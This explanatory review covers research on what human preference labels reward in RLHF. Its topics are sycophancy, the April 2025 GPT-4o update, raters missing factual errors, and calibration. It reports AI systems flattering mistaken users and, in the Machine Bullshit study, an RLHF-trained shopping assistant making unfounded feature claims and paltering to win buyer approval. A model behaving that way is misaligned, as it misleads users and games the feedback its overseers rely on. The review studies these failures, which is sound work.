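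The reward gap comes from the labels, particularly those on pairs where one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Shapira and colleagues convert the win rate in each pair into a score difference and average these differences. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, this average equals the mean reward gap.

Training can reduce agreement even when agreeing answers win most of the comparisons. Suppose 90% of them beat the corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but the average score difference is −0.09, so gentle training would reduce agreement. The strong objection to a few answers outweighs the mild preference for many here only because raters reject those few almost unanimously. An error that half the raters miss would not have this effect.

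Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement because an agreeing answer feels more supportive, or because the rater shares the user's misconception. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They have not tested this conjecture.

Their experiments measure how often reward models favour agreement. The researchers took factual questions, many from the datasets TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and added pressure from the user. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer but admits to being unsure. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers with the model instructed to support the user and 64 with it instructed to put factual accuracy first. They scored all 128 with three public reward models, which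 were trained on human comparisons and have between about 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters.

Agreeing answers had the higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and correcting answers had the higher mean score on the rest. The share where agreement scored higher was slightly larger when the user challenged the model's first answer, and similar across the three reward models. Whether training raises sycophancy overall depends on how many prompts have higher scores for agreement, how large the score gaps are, and how often the base policy already agrees.

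The figure is also rough. The two instructions may have produced different styles as well as different opinions, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or warmth. A reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging tone would seem to favour agreement even if agreement itself had no effect on its scores. At least one of the prompts, a question about the model's favourite colour, has no correct answer. The reward models are also small by the standards of 2026, and commercial ones may behave differently.

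Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They had a different language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on the others. Some match was expected because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers. It is more informative that a gap measured on one model's answers predicted the direction of change in another's. They also found that the second model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before. That fits the theory, but a single before-and-after comparison can't show that the reward gap was the cause.

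As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = β × log(m₁ / m₀)

Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the base policy's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. If m₁ is smaller than m₀, there is no penalty. Suppose the base policy agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, every agreeing answer scores 1 point more than every correction, and β is 1. Ordinary training would raise agreement to 54%, while a penalty of 1 keeps it at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the penalized policy is the closest to the ordinarily trained one among all policies that do not increase agreement.

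The penalty doesn't reduce the sycophancy already in the base policy. It also requires the developer to know which prompts contain a false belief and to detect agreement reliably. Detecting agreement is difficult because a model can endorse a belief indirectly, for example by mentioning only the evidence in its favour, and training against an imperfect detector may encourage this. Shapira and colleagues did not test their formula, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

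The same rule would amplify other biases that raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions may shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. If so, averaging their labels would not remove the shift. They have not yet collected data on this hypothesis.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

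OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a fuller account. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and the relative weights of these signals affect how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

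A modest increase in the weight of the user signal could make training increase agreement instead of reducing it, even if the primary signal doesn't change. By the covariance rule, a feature's covariance with a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of its covariances with each reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores answers that agree with the user 0.5 lower than answers that correct them, and the user signal scores them 2.5 higher. If the user signal has 10% of the weight, the combined gap is −0.2 and training reduces agreement. At 20%, the gap is +0.1 and training increases it.

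Thumbs ratings also come from the person who wrote the message, and Shapira and colleagues expect the bias towards agreement to be strongest in that case. A user who is wrong about something may well give a thumbs-down to a correction.

OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy, so by the company's own standard the update gave too much weight to agreement. It is less clear how much the thumbs ratings contributed to this. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company did not publish the weights of its signals or the results of training without the thumbs ratings, so outsiders can't separate the effects.

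OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and its other evaluations generally looked good. A small number of users had also tried the model and seemed to like it, and OpenAI released the update largely because of that trial. Such trials measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up would probably do well on them, whether or not it was telling users the truth.

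## How can one tell which qualities raters reward?

In OpenAI's trial of its April 2025 update, users seemed to like the new model, but the trial didn't show why. They could have given a thumbs-up for warmth, agreement or longer answers. To find how much raters' choices reward one quality, researchers have to compare many choices. They can regress choices on the differences between answers, compare what people say they value with what they rate highly, edit one quality while keeping the rest of an answer fixed, or test a model before and after training.

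### Regressing choices on differences

A regression splits the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula into parts. For each pair, the researcher measures how far answer A exceeds answer B on each quality (d₁, d₂ and so on), then finds the weights w that make the recorded choices most probable:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(w₁ × d₁ + w₂ × d₂ + …)

In the earlier invented example, accuracy had a weight of 0.41 and polish 1.10. A regression can recover such weights even from pairs that differ in both qualities, as long as the two don't always go together.

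A small weight may mean that raters don't care about a quality or that they don't notice it. Suppose raters who spot an error choose the accurate answer 95% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of about 3, but they spot errors in only a fifth of the pairs and otherwise choose at random. The accurate answer then wins 59% of the time, and the regression gives accuracy a weight of 0.36. Raters who noticed every error but cared so little that they chose the accurate answer only 59% of the time would produce the same weight. More time or expertise would help raters who miss errors, but raters who don't care about them need different instructions.

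Asking about each quality separately helps to tell these cases apart. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 LLM judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes. After excluding two judges strongly biased by answer order, they found that even when two judges picked different winners, they agreed 85.9% of the time on which answer had more of a given attribute. So the judges mostly agreed about the attributes but differed in how much importance they gave them. Factual accuracy was an exception, with only 64.2% agreement (chance would give about 50%). Seven human raters also agreed more about attributes (92.3%) than about winners (62.1%), but they compared just 23 hand-picked cases.

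### Letting the data suggest the qualities

An ordinary regression covers only the qualities that somebody thought to measure. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an algorithm to find how the answers in a dataset differ, then checks which of those differences predict the labels.

They first turn each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content, and subtract one answer's list from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct each of these differences from a few features. It has 32 features, but only about four can be active for a typical pair. This limit encourages each feature to represent one recognisable difference, such as the use of emojis. The feature's sign shows which answer has more of that quality.

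A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and writes a short description of the feature, such as "refuses user's request". A second model applies that description to 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if the second model's judgements correlate significantly with the feature's values, which leaves about 20 of the 32 features in an average dataset.

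Only the last step uses the raters' choices. For each feature separately, the researchers fit this regression:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in word count)

They then convert β into a difference in win rate. On LMArena, a website where the public votes between answers from two anonymous models, answer A's predicted win rate is 19 percentage points higher when A has more Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type) than when B does. Because the order of the answers is random, the more formatted answer wins about 60% of the time at equal length, a Bradley–Terry weight of roughly 0.38. The difference for refusing the user's request is −31 points, so the refusing answer wins about 35% of the time, a weight of roughly −0.64.

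### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences, the qualities that vary within a dataset's pairs, from expressed preferences, the qualities that predict what raters choose. If both answers in every pair give the correct paracetamol dose, they never differ in the dose's accuracy, so the labels are consistent with any weight raters might give it. A reward model trained on these pairs would learn nothing about wrong doses, even if pharmacists labelled every pair, and its score for an answer with a wrong dose would depend on how it generalised from other differences.

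The way a developer generates answers limits what a model can learn from the labels. In two of the datasets that Movva and colleagues studied, PRISM and Community Alignment, people received the same instruction to start conversations about their values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the topic. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values. These are fairly uniform in style but differ in content, for example in whether they offer practical steps or advice about mindset.

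### What raters rewarded in seven datasets

The table gives examples of large effects in each dataset, in percentage points of win rate at equal length. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and PKU-SafeRLHF is another dataset focused on safety. In the Reddit data, the comment with more upvotes is the winner. Tulu 3 is a mixture of data for training an open model.

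| Dataset | Raised the win rate | Lowered the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
| Community Alignment | Concrete, practical suggestions (+36) | Prose instead of lists (−48) |
| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity (+14) | Going along with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM | An informative answer of several sentences (+44) | Declining to give a view on a controversial topic (−14) |
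| Reddit | Concise, direct advice (+31) | A brief reply with no substance (−12) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | A reflective, essay-style answer (+10) | Fulfilling a harmful request (−34) |
| Tulu 3 | Coherent, fluent language (+43) | A short, minimal answer (−34) |

Raters in HH-RLHF penalised answers that went along with violent or illegal requests, while LMArena voters penalised refusals. A developer who merges the two datasets may be training on contradictory labels. The weight raters give to safety depends on who they are, what they were asked to do and what they were shown.

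Movva and colleagues consider many of the LMArena votes misaligned because the refused requests are toxic in the pairs where the refusal feature is strongest. That judgement depends on how much weight a developer intends to give refusals. The four examples they print all ask for fiction with sexual or grotesque content, and developers differ on how much of that content they allow.

To find out whether these votes matter in training, the researchers reversed the labels on up to 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature. They then trained a small reward model, based on Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, on each version of the data. Accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, was 8.9% with the original labels and 46.2% with the altered ones. Guessing would score 25%, so training on the original votes had led the model to favour unsafe answers. Scores on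 other abilities, such as maths and following instructions, did not change by more than the margin of error.

This is stronger evidence than the regression because the researchers changed the labels and observed the result. However, they tested a reward model rather than a language model trained with one, and the corrected version got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

The study does not measure whether raters reward factual accuracy, which is a large gap. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, including maths and coding questions, because correctness might dominate those labels and text embeddings are unlikely to encode it. For example, two answers about paracetamol that differ only in saying 4 or 6 grams would probably have almost the same embedding. Accuracy is missing from the table because of this method, so its absence is not evidence that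 raters ignored it.

The features also explain some datasets much better than others. They achieve 93% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. Movva and colleagues suggest that part of the gap may come from information hard to capture without the prompt, such as whether an answer is correct.

### Comparing stated priorities with ratings

PRISM also lets researchers compare the qualities people say they value with the ones they reward in their ratings. Participants first rated how important various qualities of AI answers were to them, from 0 to 100, and then held up to seven conversations. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed the data from 1,396 people and 29,347 rated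 answers.

They computed twelve features from the text of each answer, seven of them intended as proxies for qualities in the survey. They then regressed the ratings on these features, comparing only answers to the same message and controlling for which model wrote each answer and where the answer appeared on the screen. The last column below shows the change in rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature.

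| Quality in the survey | Stated importance | Feature of the text | Rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 88.7 | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | −0.51 |
| Safety | 80.5 | Caution markers | 0.05 |
| Helpfulness | 89.6 | Similarity to the prompt | 3.69 |
| Not asked about | – | Length | 5.56 |
| Not asked about | – | Lists and headings | 1.93 |
| Not asked about | – | Refusal language | −2.14 |

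These measures are too crude to show that people claim to value facts and safety but reward long answers. Counting numbers and capitalised words, mostly names, does not measure truth, because a wrong figure counts as much as a correct one and an invented expert as much as a real one. The caution markers are words and phrases such as "risk" and "be careful", which a safe answer such as a pasta recipe doesn't need. The two columns of figures also have different units, so subtracting one from the other would not measure the gap between what people claim to value and what they reward.

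Safety may also have varied too little to affect the ratings much. Participants rated the answers they chose 85.1 out of 100 for safety on average, the highest average for any of the seven qualities. If most of the rejected answers were safe too, the ratings could not show how strongly people would have objected to a dangerous one.

Stated priorities matched ratings more closely when Chen and colleagues measured how people perceived each model instead of features of its text. After each conversation, participants had marked their top-rated answer on the seven qualities. The researchers used these marks to build a profile of each model, then tested the profiles on other participants. People who gave a quality relatively high priority also gave higher ratings to the models that others perceived as strong on it. When a person's priority for a quality was one standard deviation higher, the weight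 on the matching profile was 0.93 rating points higher, compared with 0.08 for the text features. When the researchers matched each priority with the profile for a different quality, the average effect was close to zero.

The participants' stated priorities therefore carried over into their ratings, though this could not be seen in the simple text features. But a model that people perceive as factual may not be factual. Participants tended to perceive longer answers as more factual and informative, so when they rewarded length, they may partly have been rewarding apparent accuracy.

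The figure for length may not apply to newer models. PRISM dates from late 2023 and capped the length of answers, and the median answer had 57 words. A preference for 100 words over 50 doesn't imply one for 1,000 over 500. When participants later compared two answers from the same model, the figure fell from 5.56 points to 1.84. People also differed, and those who asked for shorter answers in some conversations gave length less weight in others. A specific request was therefore more informative about this preference than a general list of priorities.

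### Editing one quality at a time

To test whether a quality causes a preference, a researcher can change only that quality in an answer and compare reactions to the two versions. This is easy for the paracetamol answer, since replacing 4 with 6 changes only its accuracy. Length and tone are harder to isolate. Researchers usually change them by having a language model rewrite the whole answer, which tends to change other qualities too.

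In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrate the problem using film reviews. They added typing errors only to reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to begin with a consonant instead of a vowel, or the reverse. The first letter should make no difference to a reward model, but GPT-4o also corrected the typing errors. In one example the original scored −7.6 and the rewrite −5.6, so starting with a vowel appeared to lower the score by 2 points.

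They solve this by rewriting the text a second time, so that it again begins with the original kind of letter, and comparing the two rewrites. In the example, the second rewrite also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero, which is correct. The method works if rewriting has similar side effects in both directions and these add the same amount to the score whatever the quality under study. When Reber and colleagues applied it to several leading public reward models, the effect of length was much smaller than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested. They conclude that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons.

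Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewriting to compare reward models' preferences with people's. The researchers tested length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 pairs for each quality and three human judgements per pair. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in about 39% of pairs. They often preferred vague or jargon-filled answers when people did not, so a reward model can favour a quality more than human judges do.

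That does not prove that training distorted the labels, because the people in the experiment had not labelled the reward models' training data. The rewrites also did not always change only one quality. In one printed example, the longer version of a sentence about exercise also has more jargon and adds details, such as how many minutes to exercise. Someone who chose it might have wanted the details rather than the length.

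Comparing an answer with a copy edited to change one quality may make that quality unusually easy to notice. A rater who sees two answers that are identical except for a drug dose will look straight at the dose. In ordinary labelling, the same rater might compare two long answers that differ in dozens of ways. An editing experiment could therefore show that raters care about accuracy but overstate how much it affects their ordinary labels.

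### Testing a model before and after training

Developers also test each quality before and after training, because the model's behavior is what matters. *Thomson* (2026) reports that multilingual ability, reasoning and safety improved most over a DPO stage, while coding and writing got slightly worse. The training method and the base policy also affect these results, so the losses don't show that raters undervalued good writing.

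A control run can rule out some explanations. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026) trained the same model in two ways to help people reframe how they explain events in their lives. One version learned from preference pairs through DPO, and the other only imitated the preferred answers. An LLM judge's score for coping rose by 0.70 with DPO and by 0.15 with imitation. Its score for coherence rose by 0.08 with DPO but fell by 0.19 with imitation. Both versions learned from the same preferred answers, so those answers alone can't explain the loss of coherence.

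Tracking individual pairs, as Whitfill and Slocum did, can reveal losses that don't show up in an average. In one experiment in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), a model was trained for helpfulness and then for harmlessness. After the harmlessness training, its margin in favour of the more helpful answer had grown on only 39.3% of the held-out helpfulness pairs.

Researchers can also ask people to compare the models directly. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants saw answers from four models, with the base model as the reference. They picked the answer they liked most and, separately, the one that felt most personalised. Asking both questions can show whether training improved a quality without making people like the answers more.

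### How the estimates can mislead

Qualities that tend to occur together are hard to separate. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,038 votes by 779 users on data analyses by AI agents. In a regression that controlled only for which models were competing and the order of the reports, one standard deviation more words multiplied the odds of winning by 1.28. Adding figures, tables, running time and five other features to the regression lowered this factor to 0.81 (95% interval 0.52 to 1.26). The factor for figures was 1.68. The apparent preference for longer text could therefore be a preference for the figures and tables that came with it.

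Controlling for more variables can hide part of a real effect. If a report needs to be long to hold useful tables, controlling for tables removes part of the real benefit of length. Movva and colleagues have the opposite problem, because their regressions control only for length. Refusals rarely contain headings or lists, so some of the 19 points for Markdown on LMArena may reflect raters' dislike of refusals.

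Poor proxies can make an important quality look irrelevant. None of the nine features in DSArena measures whether an analysis is correct, although users gave "More accurate" as a reason in 48.5% of the votes that came with reasons. Sun and colleagues found 37 pairs in which three LLM judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 15 of them (40.5%). This hints that presentation can outweigh correctness, but the sample is small and the standard of correctness was the judges' opinion. Correctness can turn out to be important when researchers label it directly. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025), it was among the best predictors of which explanations people preferred.

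The estimated weights also depend on how ties are counted. In a small test in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators marked 39 of 96 pairs as equally good. In the other 57, they preferred the answer with the higher automatic correctness score 41 times. Leaving out the ties gives that answer a win rate of 72%, or a Bradley–Terry score difference of 0.94. Counting each tie as half a win gives 63% and 0.53. Movva and colleagues leave ties out of their regressions, which can make weights look larger than they would be across all pairs. Forcing raters to choose has the opposite effect, because random choices between equally good answers pull the weights towards zero.

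Finally, a feature can predict choices without being the reason for them. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasise sustainability have a win rate 34 points lower. The printed examples include a user who wanted outfit ideas for a formal event and another who wanted help building a first website, so raters were probably objecting to the digression. Movva and colleagues warn that models can learn a feature even if it did not cause people's choices. A reward model trained on these labels might therefore penalise answers that discuss sustainability even when the user has asked about it.

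## Is factual accuracy underweighted?

The features that Movva and colleagues extracted and the text measures applied to PRISM could not distinguish true figures from false ones, so measuring how much raters reward accuracy requires someone to check the answers. People who say that preference labels neglect accuracy may mean that raters miss factual errors, that raters notice errors but give them little weight, or that training makes models less truthful. The first can be true without the third, because a model can become more accurate overall even if its raters miss half of its errors.

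### Errors that raters miss

The claim that preference labels underweight factual accuracy comes largely from *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023). They collected 900 texts, made up of news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four language models wrote most of the texts, and people wrote the rest. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten types of error, such as repetition, factual mistakes and refusing a reasonable request, with instructions to look up facts on Google or Wikipedia. A separate group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

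The researchers then used lasso regression, which shrinks unhelpful weights to zero, to predict the overall scores from the errors. Each weight is the expected drop in the score when a text contains that error. Refusals had the largest weight. Factual errors had a much smaller one, as did inconsistencies, where a text misrepresents something in the request, such as the article it is meant to summarise. Four types of error had zero weight, but each occurred in fewer than 1% of texts, so this is weak evidence of how much raters care about them.

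People giving overall scores may have missed many factual errors rather than excused them, because nobody had asked them to look anything up. A second experiment suggests that even people who were checking for errors missed many. Hosking and colleagues gave the models a hidden instruction to answer either cautiously and uncertainly or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers again marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers to estimate the true error rates.

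| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, but crowdworkers found the fewest there. Crowdworkers reported errors in the assertive answers at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate, compared with more than half for the cautious answers.

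Individual raters may have done somewhat better than these figures imply. In the first experiment, the researchers took the majority view of four crowdworkers and counted a tie as half an error. If they did the same here, and each crowdworker independently spotted 30% of the errors, the combined figure would be about 22%, close to the 21% in the first row. The researchers' own sample, with roughly 60 answers per instruction and a margin of error of around 10 percentage points, was also too small to establish that the assertive answers contained more errors than the ordinary ones. But for both sets of answers, the gap between the two groups of checkers is too wide to be chance, and neither the way votes were combined nor the small sample explains why tone would matter so much.

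Raters may also judge accuracy partly by their general impression of an answer. In one study, some pairs included an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt, as an attention check. Crowdworkers were told to judge facts regardless of the request, but they marked more factual errors in these misplaced answers. A good impression may lead raters to mark fewer errors, which would fit PRISM's finding that people tended to perceive longer answers as more factual.

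### Do raters discount the errors they notice?

A dataset from NVIDIA is the best evidence that preference labels don't underweight factual accuracy. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 people in the United States rated 21,362 answers from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including overall helpfulness. At least three people rated each answer. The table compares how closely the other four ratings tracked helpfulness in this dataset and in its predecessor, HelpSteer. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two ratings always rise and fall together.

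| Quality | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |

In HelpSteer2, an answer that scored one point higher for correctness scored 0.94 points higher for helpfulness on average, while wordiness made almost no difference. Taken at face value, this nearly reverses the earlier finding, because raters with detailed guidelines gave accuracy most of the weight.

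But several features of the data inflate the correlation. The correctness scale also covered completeness, so an answer that ignored half of the request would lose marks for both correctness and helpfulness. The same people gave both ratings, so a general impression of an answer could affect both. The project also discarded about half of all annotations and kept the three raters who agreed most on each answer. Averaging several ratings removes random noise, and this alone would raise the correlation compared with HelpSteer, where only one person rated each answer. Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation, which could also be right. They suggest that because the newer answers were nearly all coherent, their helpfulness depended on their accuracy.

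The larger limitation is that an error nobody notices doesn't lower either rating. People may mark an answer down heavily for the mistakes they see and still miss many others, so HelpSteer2 doesn't contradict the crowdworkers' poor record at finding errors.

Raters in this project initially disagreed a good deal about what was correct. Their agreement on correctness started at 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Clearer guidelines, human reviews and the removal of unreliable raters raised it to 0.72, and filtering out answers with large disagreements raised it to 0.79. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examines a related dataset that keeps each person's rating. Correctness ratings differed by at least two points on the five-point scale for 42% of the answers, almost the same share as for helpfulness (43%), which sounds more subjective. LLM judges have the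 same difficulty, since those that Cao and colleagues tested agreed on factual accuracy far less often than on other attributes.

There is less evidence that raters knowingly forgive errors. DSArena's users often chose the less correct of two reports, but they may not have known which one that was. Hosking and colleagues cite a similar result from Kabir and colleagues' study of programming questions. People preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The figures don't show whether people noticed the errors.

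One way to find out would be to point out the error to half of the raters and compare their choices with everyone else's, but none of these studies did that. The 2023 study came closest by comparing people who had checked for errors before giving an overall score with people who had not. The checkers' scores tracked the errors more closely, which suggests that people give accuracy more weight when they are paying attention to it. But the checkers had marked those errors themselves, so some of the difference may come from trying to be consistent.

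### Training a model to please a buyer

Raters can't reward the truth if they can't find out what it is. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied this situation with an AI shopping assistant. A buyer wants a product with a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, but can see only the prices of three products. The assistant has a table of their features, sometimes with gaps. The researchers created three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios, in which the table listed the cheapest product as having the wanted feature, listed it as lacking the feature, or gave no information. An LLM judge then classified what the assistant told the buyer.

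The main comparison is between Llama-3-8b, a small open model, before and after RLHF that aimed at the buyer's immediate satisfaction.

| What the assistant's table showed | Said the product had the feature, before RLHF | Said the product had the feature, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

RLHF multiplied the odds of an unfounded positive claim by about 21 when the assistant had no information, and by only slightly less, about 16, when its table showed that the feature was absent. Buyers still rated the answers higher after RLHF, giving more than 80% of them the top mark.

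The title uses "bullshit" in the sense of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who meant speech produced without regard for whether it is true. To measure this, Liang and colleagues define a Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

Here p is the probability that the model gives to a statement being true when it answers a separate multiple-choice question. The variable y is 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it tells the user that it is false. The correlation r between them, taken over many statements, is:

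r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q × (1 − q))

In this formula, μ₁ is the average p for statements the model asserts, μ₀ is the average for those it denies, σ is the standard deviation of p, and q is the share of statements it asserts.

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to five products having a feature and 0.1 to five others. If it claims the feature for the first five and denies it for the rest, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it claims the feature for all but one of the unlikely products, and for all five likely ones, r falls to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would also score 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs. A model with mistaken beliefs also scores low if its claims match them, so the index measures indifference to the truth rather than inaccuracy.

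RLHF raised the index by 0.285, with a 95% interval from 0.216 to 0.355. The researchers conclude that the model had mainly become uncommitted to reporting what it knew, rather than confused about the products. Their conclusion holds only if the multiple-choice question fairly measures what the model "believes", and training could have changed how the model answers such questions.

Some of the misleading answers relied on paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. A rater who fact-checked every sentence could still approve such an answer. Paltering became 57.8 percentage points more common after RLHF, and each instance was associated with a bigger loss to the buyer than before.

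The size of these effects probably doesn't generalise. In this marketplace, buyers can't check claims, they rate the assistant before they discover what they bought, and their satisfaction is the training target. Commercial developers also train on correctness and safety. The RLHF models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, were small and already dated in 2025. When the researchers tested the trained models on 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of AI assistant, unverified claims rose by 9.4 points, compared with 55.6 in the marketplace. On political questions the rise was 4.2 points. Those counts also rely on an LLM judge applying categories that people barely agree on. The findings about product features are more reliable, because the researchers knew which features each product had.

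Whenever people rate an answer before they can learn whether it is true, a pleasing false claim can earn the same reward as a pleasing true one. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, which was trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, suggests that this problem can also affect large commercial models.

### Confidence that outruns accuracy

A user who can't check an answer may rely on how sure the model sounds, which works only if the model is calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The gap grew on harder questions because confidence fell more slowly than accuracy. Stated confidence was therefore least reliable on the questions where users most needed a warning that the answer might be wrong.

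Preference training could make models overconfident if raters favour answers that sound sure. In the 2023 experiments, assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores, although this may be because good answers tend to be more assertive. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that a model strongly tended to rate its confidence 10 on a scale from 0 to 10 after RLHF, while a version trained with a correction for confidence tended to answer 9. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training, but instruction tuning and RLHF make their confidence a less reliable guide to whether they are right, even when their accuracy improves.

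However, training can make models overconfident even without human preferences, so overconfidence doesn't prove that raters like confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers made models more overconfident on mathematics. The training algorithm can also matter. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), models learned to predict the probability of uncertain events. GRPO pushed their predictions towards the extremes, while PPO, the algorithm that InstructGPT used, left them well calibrated. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.24 with GRPO and below 0.01 with PPO. Removing the step in GRPO that rescales rewards by how much they vary within a group of answers also fixed the problem. All the methods were equally good at predicting which outcome was more likely, so a test of accuracy alone would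 not have shown the difference.

The evidence supports the claim that post-training often damages calibration, but it is much weaker on how much of the damage comes from preference labels. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) calls that relationship an open empirical question.

### How reward models do on factual questions

Raters' preferences often reach the trained model through a reward model, which may be better or worse than the raters at recognising errors. *RewardBench 2*, which Movva and colleagues used to test safety, also tests factuality. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built the factuality part by having language models answer 475 real user prompts, sometimes with an instruction to include subtle factual errors. Two LLMs independently judged whether each answer was accurate, and the researchers kept only the answers that got the same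 verdict from both. To pass, a reward model must score one accurate answer higher than three inaccurate ones.

The table gives percentages for the main parts of the test. Instructions covers precise demands, such as avoiding the letter u. Focus tests whether a system prefers an answer that stays on topic. The first row is the median of the 21 leading systems that Malik and colleagues list. The last row comes from *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which used a slightly smaller set of questions.

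| System | Factuality | Instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 21 leading systems, 2025 | 76.2 | 45.0 | 70.5 | 92.2 | 94.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge, 2026 | 69.1 | 45.0 | 70.7 | 68.0 | 88.6 |

A typical leading system gave its highest score to an inaccurate answer on about a quarter of the factual prompts, but to an off-topic answer on only 6% of the Focus prompts. The Skywork model was still the strongest conventional reward model that *Skill-RM* (2026) compared, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* page, which covers 188 systems, lists the test as not yet saturated. Following precise instructions is usually harder for these systems than factuality. But *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports a score of 81.9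 on precise instructions for a judge that uses rubrics, so that weakness depends heavily on the type of system.

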